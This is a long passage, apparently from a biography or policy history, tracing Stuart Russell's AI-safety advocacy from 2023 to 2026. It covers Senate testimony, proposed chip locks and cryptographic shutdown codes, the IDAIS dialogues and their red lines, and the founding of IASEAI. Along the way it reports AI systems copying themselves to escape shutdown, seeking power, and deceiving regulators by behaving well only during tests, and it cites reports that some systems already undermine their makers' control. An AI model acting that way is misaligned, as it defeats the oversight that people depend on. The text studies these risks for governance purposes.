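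Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026) reports that the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026. Two months later Russell told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that a universal shutdown mechanism would be difficult to build but necessary. According to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he wanted a shutdown code protected by cryptography, so that a dangerous model could neither read it nor turn it off, and could not get rid of it by making a copy of itself. Software alone is unlikely to prevent erasure by copying, because whoever makes the copy decides what goes into it. The computer itself would have to block any copy that lacked the code.

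### Chips that refuse to run unsafe software

Russell had suggested such hardware soon after the pause letter, and in July 2023 he explained to the senators how it might work. He thought it was essentially impossible to stop software from spreading, since even a criminal group can copy a model for almost nothing. But such a group cannot build its own chip industry, because only a few companies can make advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. He wanted to replace today's computers, which run any program not recognised as malicious, with computers that run a program only after confirming that it is safe.

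At first, the chip would check only a digital signature. An approved developer would sign each piece of software with a secret key, and the chip would contain a matching public key that can verify the signature but not create one. If anyone altered even one number in the file, the signature would no longer match and the chip would not run the file. Web browsers already make similar checks. A valid signature proves who approved the software, but not that the software is safe.

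Later, the software would come with a mathematical proof that it is safe, and the chip would check the proof. Computer scientists call this proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in a 1997 paper. Checking a proof is quick, even when finding it takes a very long time. A developer might prove, for example, that a program never writes outside its own part of the computer's memory. The check would not depend on trusting the developer or any official, because a false proof would fail it.

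Russell liked this second version because it avoids "cumbersome and potentially restrictive licensing authorities". But he asked for licences in the same testimony, and the signature version needs such an authority to decide whose signatures the chips accept. Even people who have never used AI would need its permission to run programs on their computers. It could stop a student from running a home-made program, and a government that controlled it could block an encrypted messaging service or a newspaper's app.

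The plan would work only if nearly all makers of powerful chips took part, including those in China. At the hearing, Hawley wanted the United States to separate its chip supply from China's as fast as possible. If that pushed China to build more of its own chips, a lock imposed by Washington would cover fewer of the world's computers. Nobody could add a lock to chips already in use, so the plan would take full effect only when those wore out or became too slow to matter. Russell admitted that the change would be "a huge lift for governments, industry, and users". He suggested that software companies could speed this up by making new versions of their products run only on the new machines.

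The chip would also have to inspect data as well as programs. A language model consists mostly of numbers, which a small, harmless program multiplies together. If the chip checked only the program, people could load any model they liked. The chip would then have to distinguish a model from, say, a weather forecast, which involves much the same arithmetic.

The hardest problem is deciding what the proof should prove. It may be possible to prove that a program cannot open a network connection or write files, which would rule out some of the ways it could copy itself. But this restriction would also rule out many useful AI agents, because they need the internet. No one has a mathematical definition of "does not help anyone make a biological weapon", since the same facts about a virus can help a doctor or a terrorist. Russell had conceded that nobody knew how to write a general safety criterion.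 Until someone can write one, the chips could check only signatures, which would bring all the dangers of a central authority.

Russell still supports the idea. In the ERR interview in November 2026, he said that within a year open-weight models could be powerful enough to pose a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people. Users could remove the safeguards and design biological weapons. As a possible remedy, he suggested an unremovable security lock that manufacturers would build into chips. But if the models arrive within a year, people will run them on existing chips, which don't have the lock.

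### What he told the senators about language models

Some of the technical claims Russell made in July 2023 are now out of date. He wrote that LLMs had no memory except the text in their context window, and could not deliberate for long because they pass each input through a fixed number of layers. He concluded that they had difficulty making complex plans. He also said that they could not add long numbers correctly, despite being trained on millions of examples.

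He was right about the layers, but they limit only the work a model does before producing each word. A model that writes out its intermediate steps can go through the layers again for every word and use what it has written as working memory. From 2024 companies trained models to reason this way at length before answering, and gave them tools for calculation and note-taking. Models can now add long numbers and carry out long, complicated tasks. Mowshowitz (November 2026) reported in *AI #193* that a model called GLM 5.3 had been able to compromise the Firefox web browser, which is uncomfortably close to one of the behaviours Russell wanted to forbid.

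Russell also doubted that more data and computing power alone would lead to AGI. He thought the field still needed several conceptual breakthroughs, including a consistent internal model of the world, a way to accumulate discoveries, and planning over long periods. He wrote, for example, that there was "not even the beginning of an idea" how LLMs could manage anything like LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves.

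His claim about scaling may still be literally true, because companies combined scale with tools, longer reasoning, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. But they added these to language models, whereas Russell expected the missing ideas to come largely from outside deep learning. The approach he doubted has gone much further than his testimony would have led a senator to expect. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's stock market filing, in which the company says it may imminently see "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A company selling shares has reasons to impress investors, but it also faces legal trouble if it misleads them.

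His view of China is also out of date. He had visited a month before the hearing, and told the senators that Americans "slightly overstated" the threat from Chinese AI. He said Chinese companies had mostly been copying American systems, with worse results, and that about 40 of the top 50 AI start-ups at an event he attended had state security as their main customer. By November 2026, Stokel-Walker described Chinese models as a commercial problem for the leading American laboratories.

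These mistakes do not weaken his case for regulation. He had told the senators that betting against human ingenuity was foolhardy, and that it was better to prepare too early than too late. He also quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who expected work on planning, reasoning and memory to make the chatbots of 2023 look trivial within a few years. Hassabis's forecast was more accurate than Russell's own, and it meant that Congress had less time to prepare.

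### The December forum

Russell returned to the Senate on 6 December 2023 for one of nine closed-door AI Insight Forums organised by the Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and three colleagues. Its subject was "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The 17 participants included Bengio, Andrew Ng and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Participants could submit up to five pages, according to Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*. Russell therefore referred readers to his July testimony for most of his proposals and concentrated on the burden of proof. He again mentioned nuclear power, aviation and medicines, but left out his earlier reference to sandwiches. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) asked everyone to find new analogies and avoid comparisons with nuclear power, which he thought was more dangerous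 than most uses of AI.

The statement was also stricter than the July testimony, in which Russell had wanted regulators to remove a system after it misbehaved. He now wanted developers to prove before release that it would not copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people. He called these outright prohibitions "red lines". Nobody could prove such things about a large language model, so a government that applied the rule literally would have kept all of them off the market.

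He was also more worried about open-weight models. He cited an estimate that Russia's 2016 disinformation campaign against the United States had cost about $20 million and could now be repeated for about $1,000. If an open model crossed a red line, every copy would have to stop running, so each copy would have to register itself and contain code that let a regulator shut it down. In July he had given this job to the provider. He also wrote that it was "trivially easy" to remove the safeguards from such models. The shutdown code would be no harder to remove, so without his special chips, the requirement amounts to a ban on open-weight models.

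Schumer began the discussion by giving each participant 30 seconds to state a "p(doom)", the probability that AGI would end in catastrophe. Russell rejected the question because people would decide what happened. "We're not just trying to predict the weather here," he told Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*. He was right that a single number doesn't show how the risk depends on people's decisions, but a legislator still needs some estimate of how much each policy would change the odds, such as the one Bengio had offered in July.

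Other participants thought the risk was small. Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped". Omaar, in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, urged policymakers to stay clear-eyed about grandiose and uncertain claims, and pointed out that people have often predicted ruin from new technologies. Russell told Miller that the people who put the risk at zero were almost exactly the ones with a financial interest, and that he was a little surprised the senators had invited them. That was a fair warning about motives, but it did not answer their arguments, and critics were making the same complaint about companies that warned of disaster. Russell's better reply was that sceptics would be entitled to dismiss the risk if they knew how to control such machines, but nobody in the room had claimed to know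 how.

The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* reported that Schumer wanted the Senate's committees to start writing AI legislation early in 2024. By the end of 2025, Congress had not created the agency or the licensing system Russell had asked for.

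## October 2023 to 2026: the dialogues with Chinese scientists

Much of what Russell asked the US Senate for in 2023, including the chip locks, would work only if China did something similar. In October 2023, two months before the Senate forum, he and three other scientists began a series of meetings to see whether Chinese and Western experts could agree on what AI systems should never do. They called the series the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and five meetings had taken place by April 2026.

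### Track II and its Cold War model

IDAIS is a track II dialogue, in which experts from rival countries talk unofficially and hope to inform official talks. The participants may know ministers well, but they speak for themselves and cannot commit a government to anything.

The best-known model for these dialogues is the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain discussed nuclear weapons from 1957 onwards. The conferences grew out of a 1955 manifesto by Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell, according to *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* in Noema. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) draws lessons from Pugwash and from handbooks on track II diplomacy. Heide has a personal interest in the subject, having helped to set up the first IDAIS meeting and signed its statement.

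Guest and colleagues expect scientists to agree more easily than diplomats because technical problems often have right answers that both sides can look for together. An accident with a very capable machine could also harm everyone, whereas a military advantage for one country is a loss for its rival. Scientists also give up almost nothing by signing a statement, while a minister who accepts a limit has to defend it to companies and generals.

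Pugwash's organisers believed that scientists could set aside their national loyalties. Historians cited by Guest and colleagues found that the scientists could not, although the belief helped to preserve goodwill when relations between the governments were bad. The conferences' reputation also suffered because much of their money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom many Americans considered biased towards communism. The Johnson administration kept its distance for fear of political attacks. IDAIS has been more careful about money. The Safe AI Forum, the non-profit that runs it, takes no money from AI companies. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records two grants for the dialogues, of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

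### Who takes part

Russell convened the first meeting with Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang, a former president of Baidu, both work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. FAR AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, organised the meeting with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had worked on the meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum.

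The numbers for the first four meetings come from the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, sorted by affiliation.

| Meeting | Date | Signatories | From Chinese institutions | What they added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | 19 | 4 | Registration, audits and compulsory shutdown |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | 24 | 13 | Five red lines |
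| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | 31 | 11 | Ways to enforce the red lines |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | 32 | 15 | Evidence that existing systems deceive |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | The four conveners and others | At least 2 | Attacks by criminals and terrorists |

Only six people are on all four lists: Russell, Bengio, Yao, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Heide, and Adam Gleave of FAR AI. Zhang is missing from the Venice list, although he helped to convene that meeting. Geoffrey Hinton joined in Beijing, as did Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, who advises on AI governance at Tsinghua. A few signatories were officials, including one from the OECD at Ditchley and one from Singapore in Venice, so the talks were not purely unofficial. The four lists contain only one employee of a leading American laboratory, Sam Bowman of Anthropic, and one adviser to Elon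 Musk's xAI.

### Ditchley Park: register, audit, shut down

The Ditchley signatories wanted governments to require registration of every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and models derived from them. They also wanted governments to monitor large data centres, track AI accidents and require independent audits of developers. If a system crossed a "red line", its operator would have to shut down the system and every copy immediately. Developers would have to convince regulators beforehand that their systems would not cross a red line, and for the most advanced models they would have to do so during training as well.

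This is close to what Russell had asked the Senate for in July. He put it more bluntly in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's press release, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), saying that if developers could not show that their approach was safe, "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Bengio had made similar requests at the same Senate hearing, so the overlap does not prove that Russell wrote the text. The signatures of two of China's most prominent computer scientists were new.

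The Chinese scientists signed a Chinese text that was stronger than the English one. The English text says AI may pose an existential risk in the coming decades, but the Chinese text says it "will" (将). In English, developers "should" satisfy regulators, whereas in Chinese they "must" (必须) prove their case to get the regulators' approval, which amounts to a licence.

The signatories also called on leading companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and on governments to fund independent research in at least the same proportion. Applying this demand requires a definition of safety research. For example, training a chatbot with people's ratings makes it less likely to insult a customer but also easier to sell, and a company could count the whole cost as safety spending.

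The statement came out just before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. Some accounts have confused Bletchley with the site of the dialogue, including the one in Noema, a magazine published by the institute that hosted the Venice meeting.

### Beijing: the five red lines

The Ditchley signatories had asked for red lines but had not said what they should be. They met in Beijing for two days, with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as a partner, and wrote five, which were published in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They called the list non-exhaustive and planned to add to it.

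| Red line | What it forbids |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | An AI system being able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and assist. This covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability. |
| Power seeking | An AI system taking actions that unduly increase its own power and influence. |
| Assisting weapon development | An AI system substantially increasing anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violating the biological or chemical weapons convention. |
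| Cyberattacks | An AI system being able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. |
| Deception | An AI system being able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could cross any of the other four lines, or how likely it is to do so. |

The deception line protects the others, because a regulator who relies on tests could approve a model that behaves well only during them.

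Three of the lines forbid an ability and two forbid conduct or its effects. An evaluator can test for an ability before release, for example by checking whether the model can break into a machine on a closed network. But a ban on an ability may also cover useful products, because a model that finds security holes for engineers to repair could also exploit them. The line on power seeking avoids this problem but depends on the word "unduly". An AI agent that rents more computing power to finish a job has increased its power a little, and the signatories did not say how large an increase would be undue.

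For enforcement, they proposed that governments register large models and training runs and adopt matching rules. International auditors would check each country's rules, and a country that failed the check would lose access to global markets for its AI. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross a line, by "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". Russell had told the Senate he wanted guarantees rather than best efforts, but this wording also accepted empirical testing alone, so people who thought that good tests would have to suffice could support it.

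The philosopher Toby Ord, who attended, reported "remarkable agreement" about the red lines, according to Silicon UK. The scientists spent the second day with senior Chinese officials and chief executives. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' own account, reports that the officials expressed "enthusiasm".

### Venice: how to enforce them

Six months later in Venice, the group worked on enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) is the longest of its early statements and the closest to a draft treaty. It contains three proposals.

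Under emergency preparedness agreements, each country would have an authority that detects and responds to AI incidents, and an international body would bring these authorities together. The authorities would register models, report incidents to one another and prepare contingency plans. They would also agree on tripwires, meaning warning signs that trigger a response fixed in advance. Here too, states that did not comply could lose access to markets.

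Under the safety assurance framework, regulators would set early-warning thresholds for developers some way below the red lines. If the red line were a model that could complete all ten steps of a serious cyberattack, for example, the threshold might be six steps. A developer would need to do only limited testing until its model passed the threshold. It would then have to give independent auditors access to its staff, systems and records, and submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. A government could require outside experts to approve the case before the developer trained the model further or released it. After release, automatic checks would shut the model down if someone used it outside the conditions the safety case had assumed. The signatories also suggested that AI engineers should have a personal duty to the public,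 like doctors and lawyers.

The last proposal was for global funds to pay for research on verification, so that one state could check another's claims without seeing its secrets. Possible methods include audits, tamper-proof software logs and mechanisms built into AI chips, which Russell had been recommending since 2023. The signatories no longer asked for a third of research budgets but wanted the funds to grow to "a significant fraction" of worldwide spending.

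The plan's only real penalty is the loss of market access, which would work best against the countries that matter least. Losing foreign customers would badly hurt Malaysia or Brazil. But if the United States or China broke the rules, other countries could punish it only by giving up AI products that their own businesses depended on. The penalty also wouldn't affect a model that its maker gives away or that an army keeps for its own use.

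### Shanghai and London: from future dangers to present ones

In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists discussed deception by AI systems. In their statement, they made three mostly familiar requests: safety assurance from developers, red lines that countries could verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. The statement was more urgent than earlier ones, which had treated the dangers as largely in the future, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a report by a Chinese AI safety organisation whose head signed the Shanghai statement. The signatories wrote that some systems already showed the "capability and propensity" to undermine their makers' attempts to control them.

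They also described the red lines as actions that an AI must never take, whereas the Beijing list had mainly forbidden abilities. This change was practical. Once models on the market are close to having a forbidden ability, banning that ability means demanding a recall, but companies can still try to prevent the forbidden actions.

The London meeting, at the Royal Society in April 2026, was about people misusing AI. The signatories warned that within a year criminals and terrorists with very few resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could manage. They thought some damage was now likely because preparation had started too late. They expected biological attacks to follow the same pattern more slowly.

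Their recommendations, which Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives in both languages, are much more specific than before:

- Governments and developers should agree on levels of hacking ability that trigger tests and a delayed release, in a legal compact instead of voluntary promises.
- Developers should give trusted defenders early access to new models, so that they can repair security holes, and check the identity of people who use the most dangerous ones.
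- Companies that make synthetic DNA should have to screen their orders, under rules that governments coordinate.
- Makers of open-weight models should remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, since they cannot recall a model after release.

The clause on open-weight models was a real concession by the Chinese signatories, because many Chinese companies specialise in such models. The London text also dropped red lines, market penalties and registration, and it mentions loss of control, the danger that had brought Russell into politics, only in a warning near the end. This may have been good tactics, because two rival governments can agree to stop terrorists without first agreeing on whether AI might one day escape human control.

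### Evidence of influence

Ya-Qin Zhang made the largest claim for IDAIS's influence. In the press release for the Venice meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, he said that many governments, "including China", had used its statements as a reference for their policies. He was well placed to know, but he is a founder of the dialogues, and he named no law or document. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, also says that the Ditchley and Beijing statements informed official negotiations. The ITU is a more independent source, but its claim is still too general to check.

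Access to officials is much better documented, though it doesn't show that any official changed a policy. Chinese officials met the group in Beijing and again in Shanghai. Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, a summary of a newspaper report, describes the officials' presence in 2024 as a sign of tacit official endorsement. Around the time of the Shanghai meeting, Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, and Hinton later met a vice minister of science. Russell spoke on a panel in the main forum of the World AI Conference, which China's premier had opened.

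One body, the World Economic Forum (2025), did cite the Beijing statement. It proposed "behavioural red lines" against unauthorised self-replication, breaking into computers and help with weapons of mass destruction, and named IDAIS as the source of a similar idea. But Russell had been co-chairing the Forum's council on the future of AI, and had given the Senate nearly the same list in July 2023, before IDAIS existed, so he may have brought the idea to both the Forum and IDAIS. The Forum is also not a government. In September 2025, many of the IDAIS scientists supported a global call for red lines.

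The dialogues' influence on Chinese official texts is harder to judge. The action plan released at the Shanghai conference in July 2025 calls for emergency response, sharing of threat information and mutual recognition of safety tests between countries, all of which resemble the Venice proposals. A year later, three months after the London meeting, the chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) mentioned threats to critical infrastructure and the need to keep AI under human control.

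The resemblance is weak evidence, because almost any safety expert would recommend these things. Better evidence would be an idea found in the IDAIS statements and hardly anywhere else, such as shutting a country out of AI markets if it fails an international audit. The safety provisions that Concordia AI lists from the action plan include no such idea. Chinese interest in controlling AI also predates the dialogues. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by the institute where Yudkowsky works, goes back to a national plan of 2017. Chinese leaders have other advisers, too. Zheng Nanning, who is on none of the first four lists, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and warned that summer about machines improving themselves beyond human control.

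China has also set up an AI safety association as its counterpart to other countries' safety institutes, which the Venice signatories had praised. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks the government backed the association mainly to get a place in global discussions. IDAIS might have helped by showing that such discussions existed, but that would not mean it had persuaded the government of the danger.

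The clearest trace of the dialogues is a framework published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped host that month's dialogue and employs several signatories. The framework sets red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication and deception, and the laboratory's researchers tested 18 leading models against them. Its combination of red lines and early warnings closely matches the Venice plan. But the laboratory's director had proposed red and yellow lines in the summer of 2024, after the Beijing dialogue but before the Venice one, and Western companies had published similar frameworks.

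### Official talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, two months after the Beijing dialogue. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to such talks the previous November, only weeks after the Ditchley dialogue, so the statement by 19 experts there had little time to change either government's plans. In November 2024 the presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Russell had recommended this to the Senate, but none of the IDAIS statements include it.

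The talks resumed under President Trump. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed on a new round at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September they agreed to continue the talks and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The proposed system is the closest official policy has come to a Venice proposal.

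The new alert system could easily have come about without the Venice meeting. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, so the idea of warning a rival about accidents was not new. Former American officials quoted by Chow valued the talks instead as a way to learn about China's progress and weaknesses. IDAIS was also not the only unofficial channel. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman drew on seven years in a separate track II dialogue on AI and national security. That dialogue therefore predates IDAIS, and its subject is closer to that of the alert system.

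IDAIS's largest effect has probably been to give Russell an answer to people who objected to regulation by saying "but China". He could now name Chinese scientists, and the heads of Chinese companies, who had signed up to stricter rules than Congress was considering. Guest and colleagues had hoped for this result, because each country may avoid safety measures if it believes the other will never adopt them. A signature weakens that belief, but only slightly if the signatory does not decide what the country does.

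### Objections

Guest and colleagues advise organisers to choose people who want to solve the problem and will look beyond official positions. This makes meetings productive, but it also means that the "remarkable agreement" in Beijing is little evidence of what scientists in general think. Nobody with Yann LeCun's or Andrew Ng's views signed any of the first four statements. The organisers can fairly reply that they were drafting proposals, not conducting a poll, but that reply would be stronger if they had invited more people from the companies that would have to carry out the proposals.

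Chinese participants may also be less free to disagree. Guest and colleagues expect them to have closer links to their government than the Americans, and warn that this may limit what they can say. The state funds the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which co-hosted the second meeting. Soviet scientists at Pugwash were in the same position, and Western governments still learned something from them. If Chinese scientists can sign a warning about human extinction only when the authorities allow it, their signatures are weaker evidence of what they believe, though they help show what Beijing will tolerate.

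The statements' omissions show the limits of the dialogues more clearly. The London signatories worried about non-state attackers but did not ask any state to give up its own cyberweapons. None of the published texts from Ditchley, Beijing, Venice or London includes a call for a ban on autonomous weapons, although Russell had campaigned for one since 2013. Guest and colleagues recommend that dialogues avoid military uses of AI, because discussing them encourages each side to think about beating the other. That is sensible advice for keeping a conversation going, but it excludes the subject on which the two governments distrust each other most.

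Another worry is that experts who meet to discuss safety will teach one another how to build more powerful systems. Guest and colleagues take this seriously because the two kinds of knowledge overlap, and they suggest rules against sharing technical details. They also warn that people who hear how powerful AI might become may want to build it first. A few days of discussion about red lines probably transfer far less knowledge than a published paper or a model that anyone can download.

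The most serious objection is that nobody can check whether the promises are kept. In the Cold War, satellites could count missile silos, but a model is a file that fits on a few disks. The Venice signatories admitted that verification methods still had to be developed, and asked for money to develop them. Until those methods exist, signatories are bound only by conscience. Zhang Peng, the head of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, including the one on cyberattacks. By November 2026, Mowshowitz had described Zhipu's GLM 5.3 model as able to compromise the Firefox browser. Whether that crosses the red line depends on how much damage such an attack would do, and no international body has the authority to decide.

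## 2024 to 2026: founding an international association

The dialogues with Chinese scientists each brought together a few dozen invited people for a few days. In 2024 Russell also began building a permanent organisation with members, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation that later became an affiliate, traces the association's origin to the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments' efforts to cooperate on AI then slowed. In May 2024 a steering committee chaired by Russell began planning "a global civil-society voice for safe and ethical AI", and that November the association became a non-profit corporation.

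Russell thought the companies already had such a voice. According to *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), Stellar Moments' summary of a webinar he gave that January, he argued that most people want caution but have no organised way to influence policy. He accused the companies of asking for regulation in public while their lobbyists tried to "eviscerate the European AI Act".

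The economist Mancur Olson described the underlying problem in 1965. Suppose a safety rule would cost ten companies $100 million each and be worth $10 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $3 billion and the companies would lose $1 billion. But each company would have a strong reason to hire lobbyists, and hardly anyone would write to a legislator over $10, so somebody has to pay to organise the public.

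In July 2023 Russell had complained to the Senate that the many international efforts on AI lacked coordination, and he was now adding another. But governments or large companies backed most of the existing ones. Amazon, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft, for example, were founding members of the Partnership on AI, which began in 2016.

### Members, committees and money

IASEAI has more than 2,000 members, and by January 2026 it had 136 affiliated organisations, including the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford. A council develops the association's policies and guides its work on community, research, policy and education, with help from committees and working groups. Russell is interim president, and Mark Nitzberg of CHAI is interim executive director. The association holds conferences and webinars and publishes position papers. It is headquartered in Paris, but Impala, a database of non-profits,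 lists it as a tax-exempt body in San Diego, so American donors can deduct their gifts.

Most of the association's traceable funding came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had published the pause letter. FLI's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025), a grant notice from that February, lists $1.85 million. FLI published a second notice, for $1.95 million, in July 2026. Both grants were for general support, so the association can decide how to spend them.

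IASEAI accepts no corporate gifts, which protects it from the companies it wants regulated but makes FLI's funding harder to replace. The notices are about 17 months apart, so the first grant provided roughly $1.3 million a year. If FLI withdrew, each of the 2,000 members would have to pay more than $600 a year to replace the money.

A second donor might reduce this dependence, but the most likely one has ties to the first. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* lists IASEAI with figures of $360,000 and $510,000 beside its name, though a listing is not a grant. The fund names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI, as the funder of that round.

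Russell has worked with FLI since 2015 and already agrees with most of what it wants, so FLI doesn't need to give him instructions. The dependence would matter more if the members came to disagree with FLI, for instance by deciding to put present harms first.

### The first conference

IASEAI held its first conference on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the headquarters of the OECD in Paris, days before governments met in the city for a summit on AI. Admission was free but by invitation only. According to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, people had to submit a statement of interest or propose a talk or poster. CDAC Network writes that the event drew "thousands of participants", a figure that probably includes people who watched online.

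In an interview beforehand, Russell said that AI systems must come with "cast-iron guarantees" against mass harm. He also called it unfortunate that Google seemed to have abandoned its promise not to work on AI for weapons, as reported in The Standard's *AI risks*. The News International reported that he said governments were responsible for setting up safeguards against armed AI.

Russell opened the inaugural conference by saying that humanity has two possible futures, one with safe and ethical AI and one with no AI at all, and that "We are currently pursuing a third option." Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference* also reports that he compared AI to an aeroplane that the whole human race is about to board, that has to stay in the air forever, and for which nobody has set safety standards.

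Having to fly forever makes this a much harder problem than ordinary aviation safety. If the plane had a 1 per cent chance of crashing each year, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of flying for a century. But the risk would fall over time if the crew could repair early faults in flight, as LeCun expects with AI.

ICT4Peace, an organisation that took part, listed the keynote speakers and their subjects.

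| Speaker | Position or distinction | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Turing Award winner | Benefits of AI for science, and the risks of autonomous agents |
| Anca Dragan | Head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind | Safety on the path to AGI |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Turing and Nobel laureate | Whether AI understands anything |
| Max Tegmark | President of FLI | Red lines for keeping control |
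| Margaret Mitchell | Chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models | Methods for developing ethical AI |
| Kate Crawford | University of Southern California and Microsoft Research | Environmental and social costs |
| Maria Ressa | Journalist and Nobel Peace laureate | AI and the media |
| Joseph Stiglitz | Nobel laureate in economics | Economic risks |
| Amandeep Singh Gill | UN technology envoy | Global governance |
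| Stuart Russell | President of IASEAI | Closing statement |

Dragan, who worked with Russell on the off-switch theorem in 2016, told the conference that there is "a clear technical path to misalignment". Gillian Hadfield, the legal scholar who has signed four of the IDAIS statements, spoke on a panel about what governments could do before anyone knew the right rules. She argued that they should now build the capacity to act, and set the limits later. That makes sense for a regulator, which needs staff, legal powers and access to information whatever standard it eventually enforces.

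At the end, IASEAI issued a ten-point call to action for lawmakers, academics and the public. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI*, the points include recognising the significance of new developments in AI, preventing AI from disrupting institutions and society, and spending more public money on research. The association also asked for international cooperation and binding safety standards. Lawmakers would have to provide the money and the standards, and it is much easier for voters to check whether they have than to tell whether anyone has recognised the significance of AI.

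In a statement about the conference, Russell repeated the warning from his 2014 article with Hawking almost word for word, but by then he had an organisation with a list of demands.

### What it asked for in 2026

The council considered about 50 proposals before choosing its priorities for 2026, which Russell presented at the January webinar. Five were on policy.

| Subject | What IASEAI wants | Did Russell ask the Senate for it in 2023? |
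|---|---|---|
| Right to know | People can find out whether they are dealing with a machine | Yes |
| Privacy | Companies do not share conversations with AI or train on them | Not among his main requests |
| Autonomous weapons | Limits on their use, and perhaps a binding rule for members | Yes, but without the rule for members |
| Red lines | Developers prove before release that a system will not copy itself, advise on biological weapons or impersonate people | Yes |
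| Children | AI systems do not make children emotionally dependent on them | Not among his main requests |

The rule on weapons would turn IASEAI into something like a professional body. Russell compared the rule to the American Medical Association's ban on doctors taking part in executions. IASEAI could expel a member who broke it, whereas the codes of conduct in his Reith Lectures had no such penalty. But engineers don't need to be members to get a job. The medical association has much the same problem, because state boards license American doctors. Such a rule mainly helps people who already want to refuse the work and want their profession's support.

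Russell had also refined his idea of red lines. In 2023 he had wanted regulators to treat a chatbot that defamed someone much like one that helped terrorists make a virus. He now suggested tolerating some harms more than others. Impersonating a person once a month might be acceptable, but the chance of human extinction should perhaps be no more than one in 100 million a year, or about one in a million over a century. This is a clear improvement, because it no longer requires AI systems to avoid every minor failure.

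A numerical limit on risk is also impossible to apply to today's models. Russell conceded that nobody can calculate the risk from a system that nobody understands, especially when malicious users are looking for its weaknesses. AI companies conclude that there should be no numerical limit. Russell answered with a story in which the aviation industry breeds giant birds to carry passengers. When the regulator asks for safety standards, the industry replies that it doesn't know how the birds work, that the birds keep eating passengers or dropping them in the ocean, and that it accepts no liability.

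An honest regulator would have to ground every bird. Russell accepted this and suggested that training a huge network nobody understands may be the wrong way to build AI for such purposes.

Russell also made a more practical proposal, that companies should be liable for the harm they cause. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a $1 billion accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. It prevents $20 million of expected harm a year, so a company will buy it if it has to pay for accidents, but not if it can disclaim liability. Russell said Microsoft's licence limited its liability to $5, which he called "a rude sign". If companies were liable, they would need insurance, and insurers would ask about their safeguards. American insurers responded similarly to fires caused by early domestic wiring, supporting Underwriters Laboratories, which still certifies electrical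 products.

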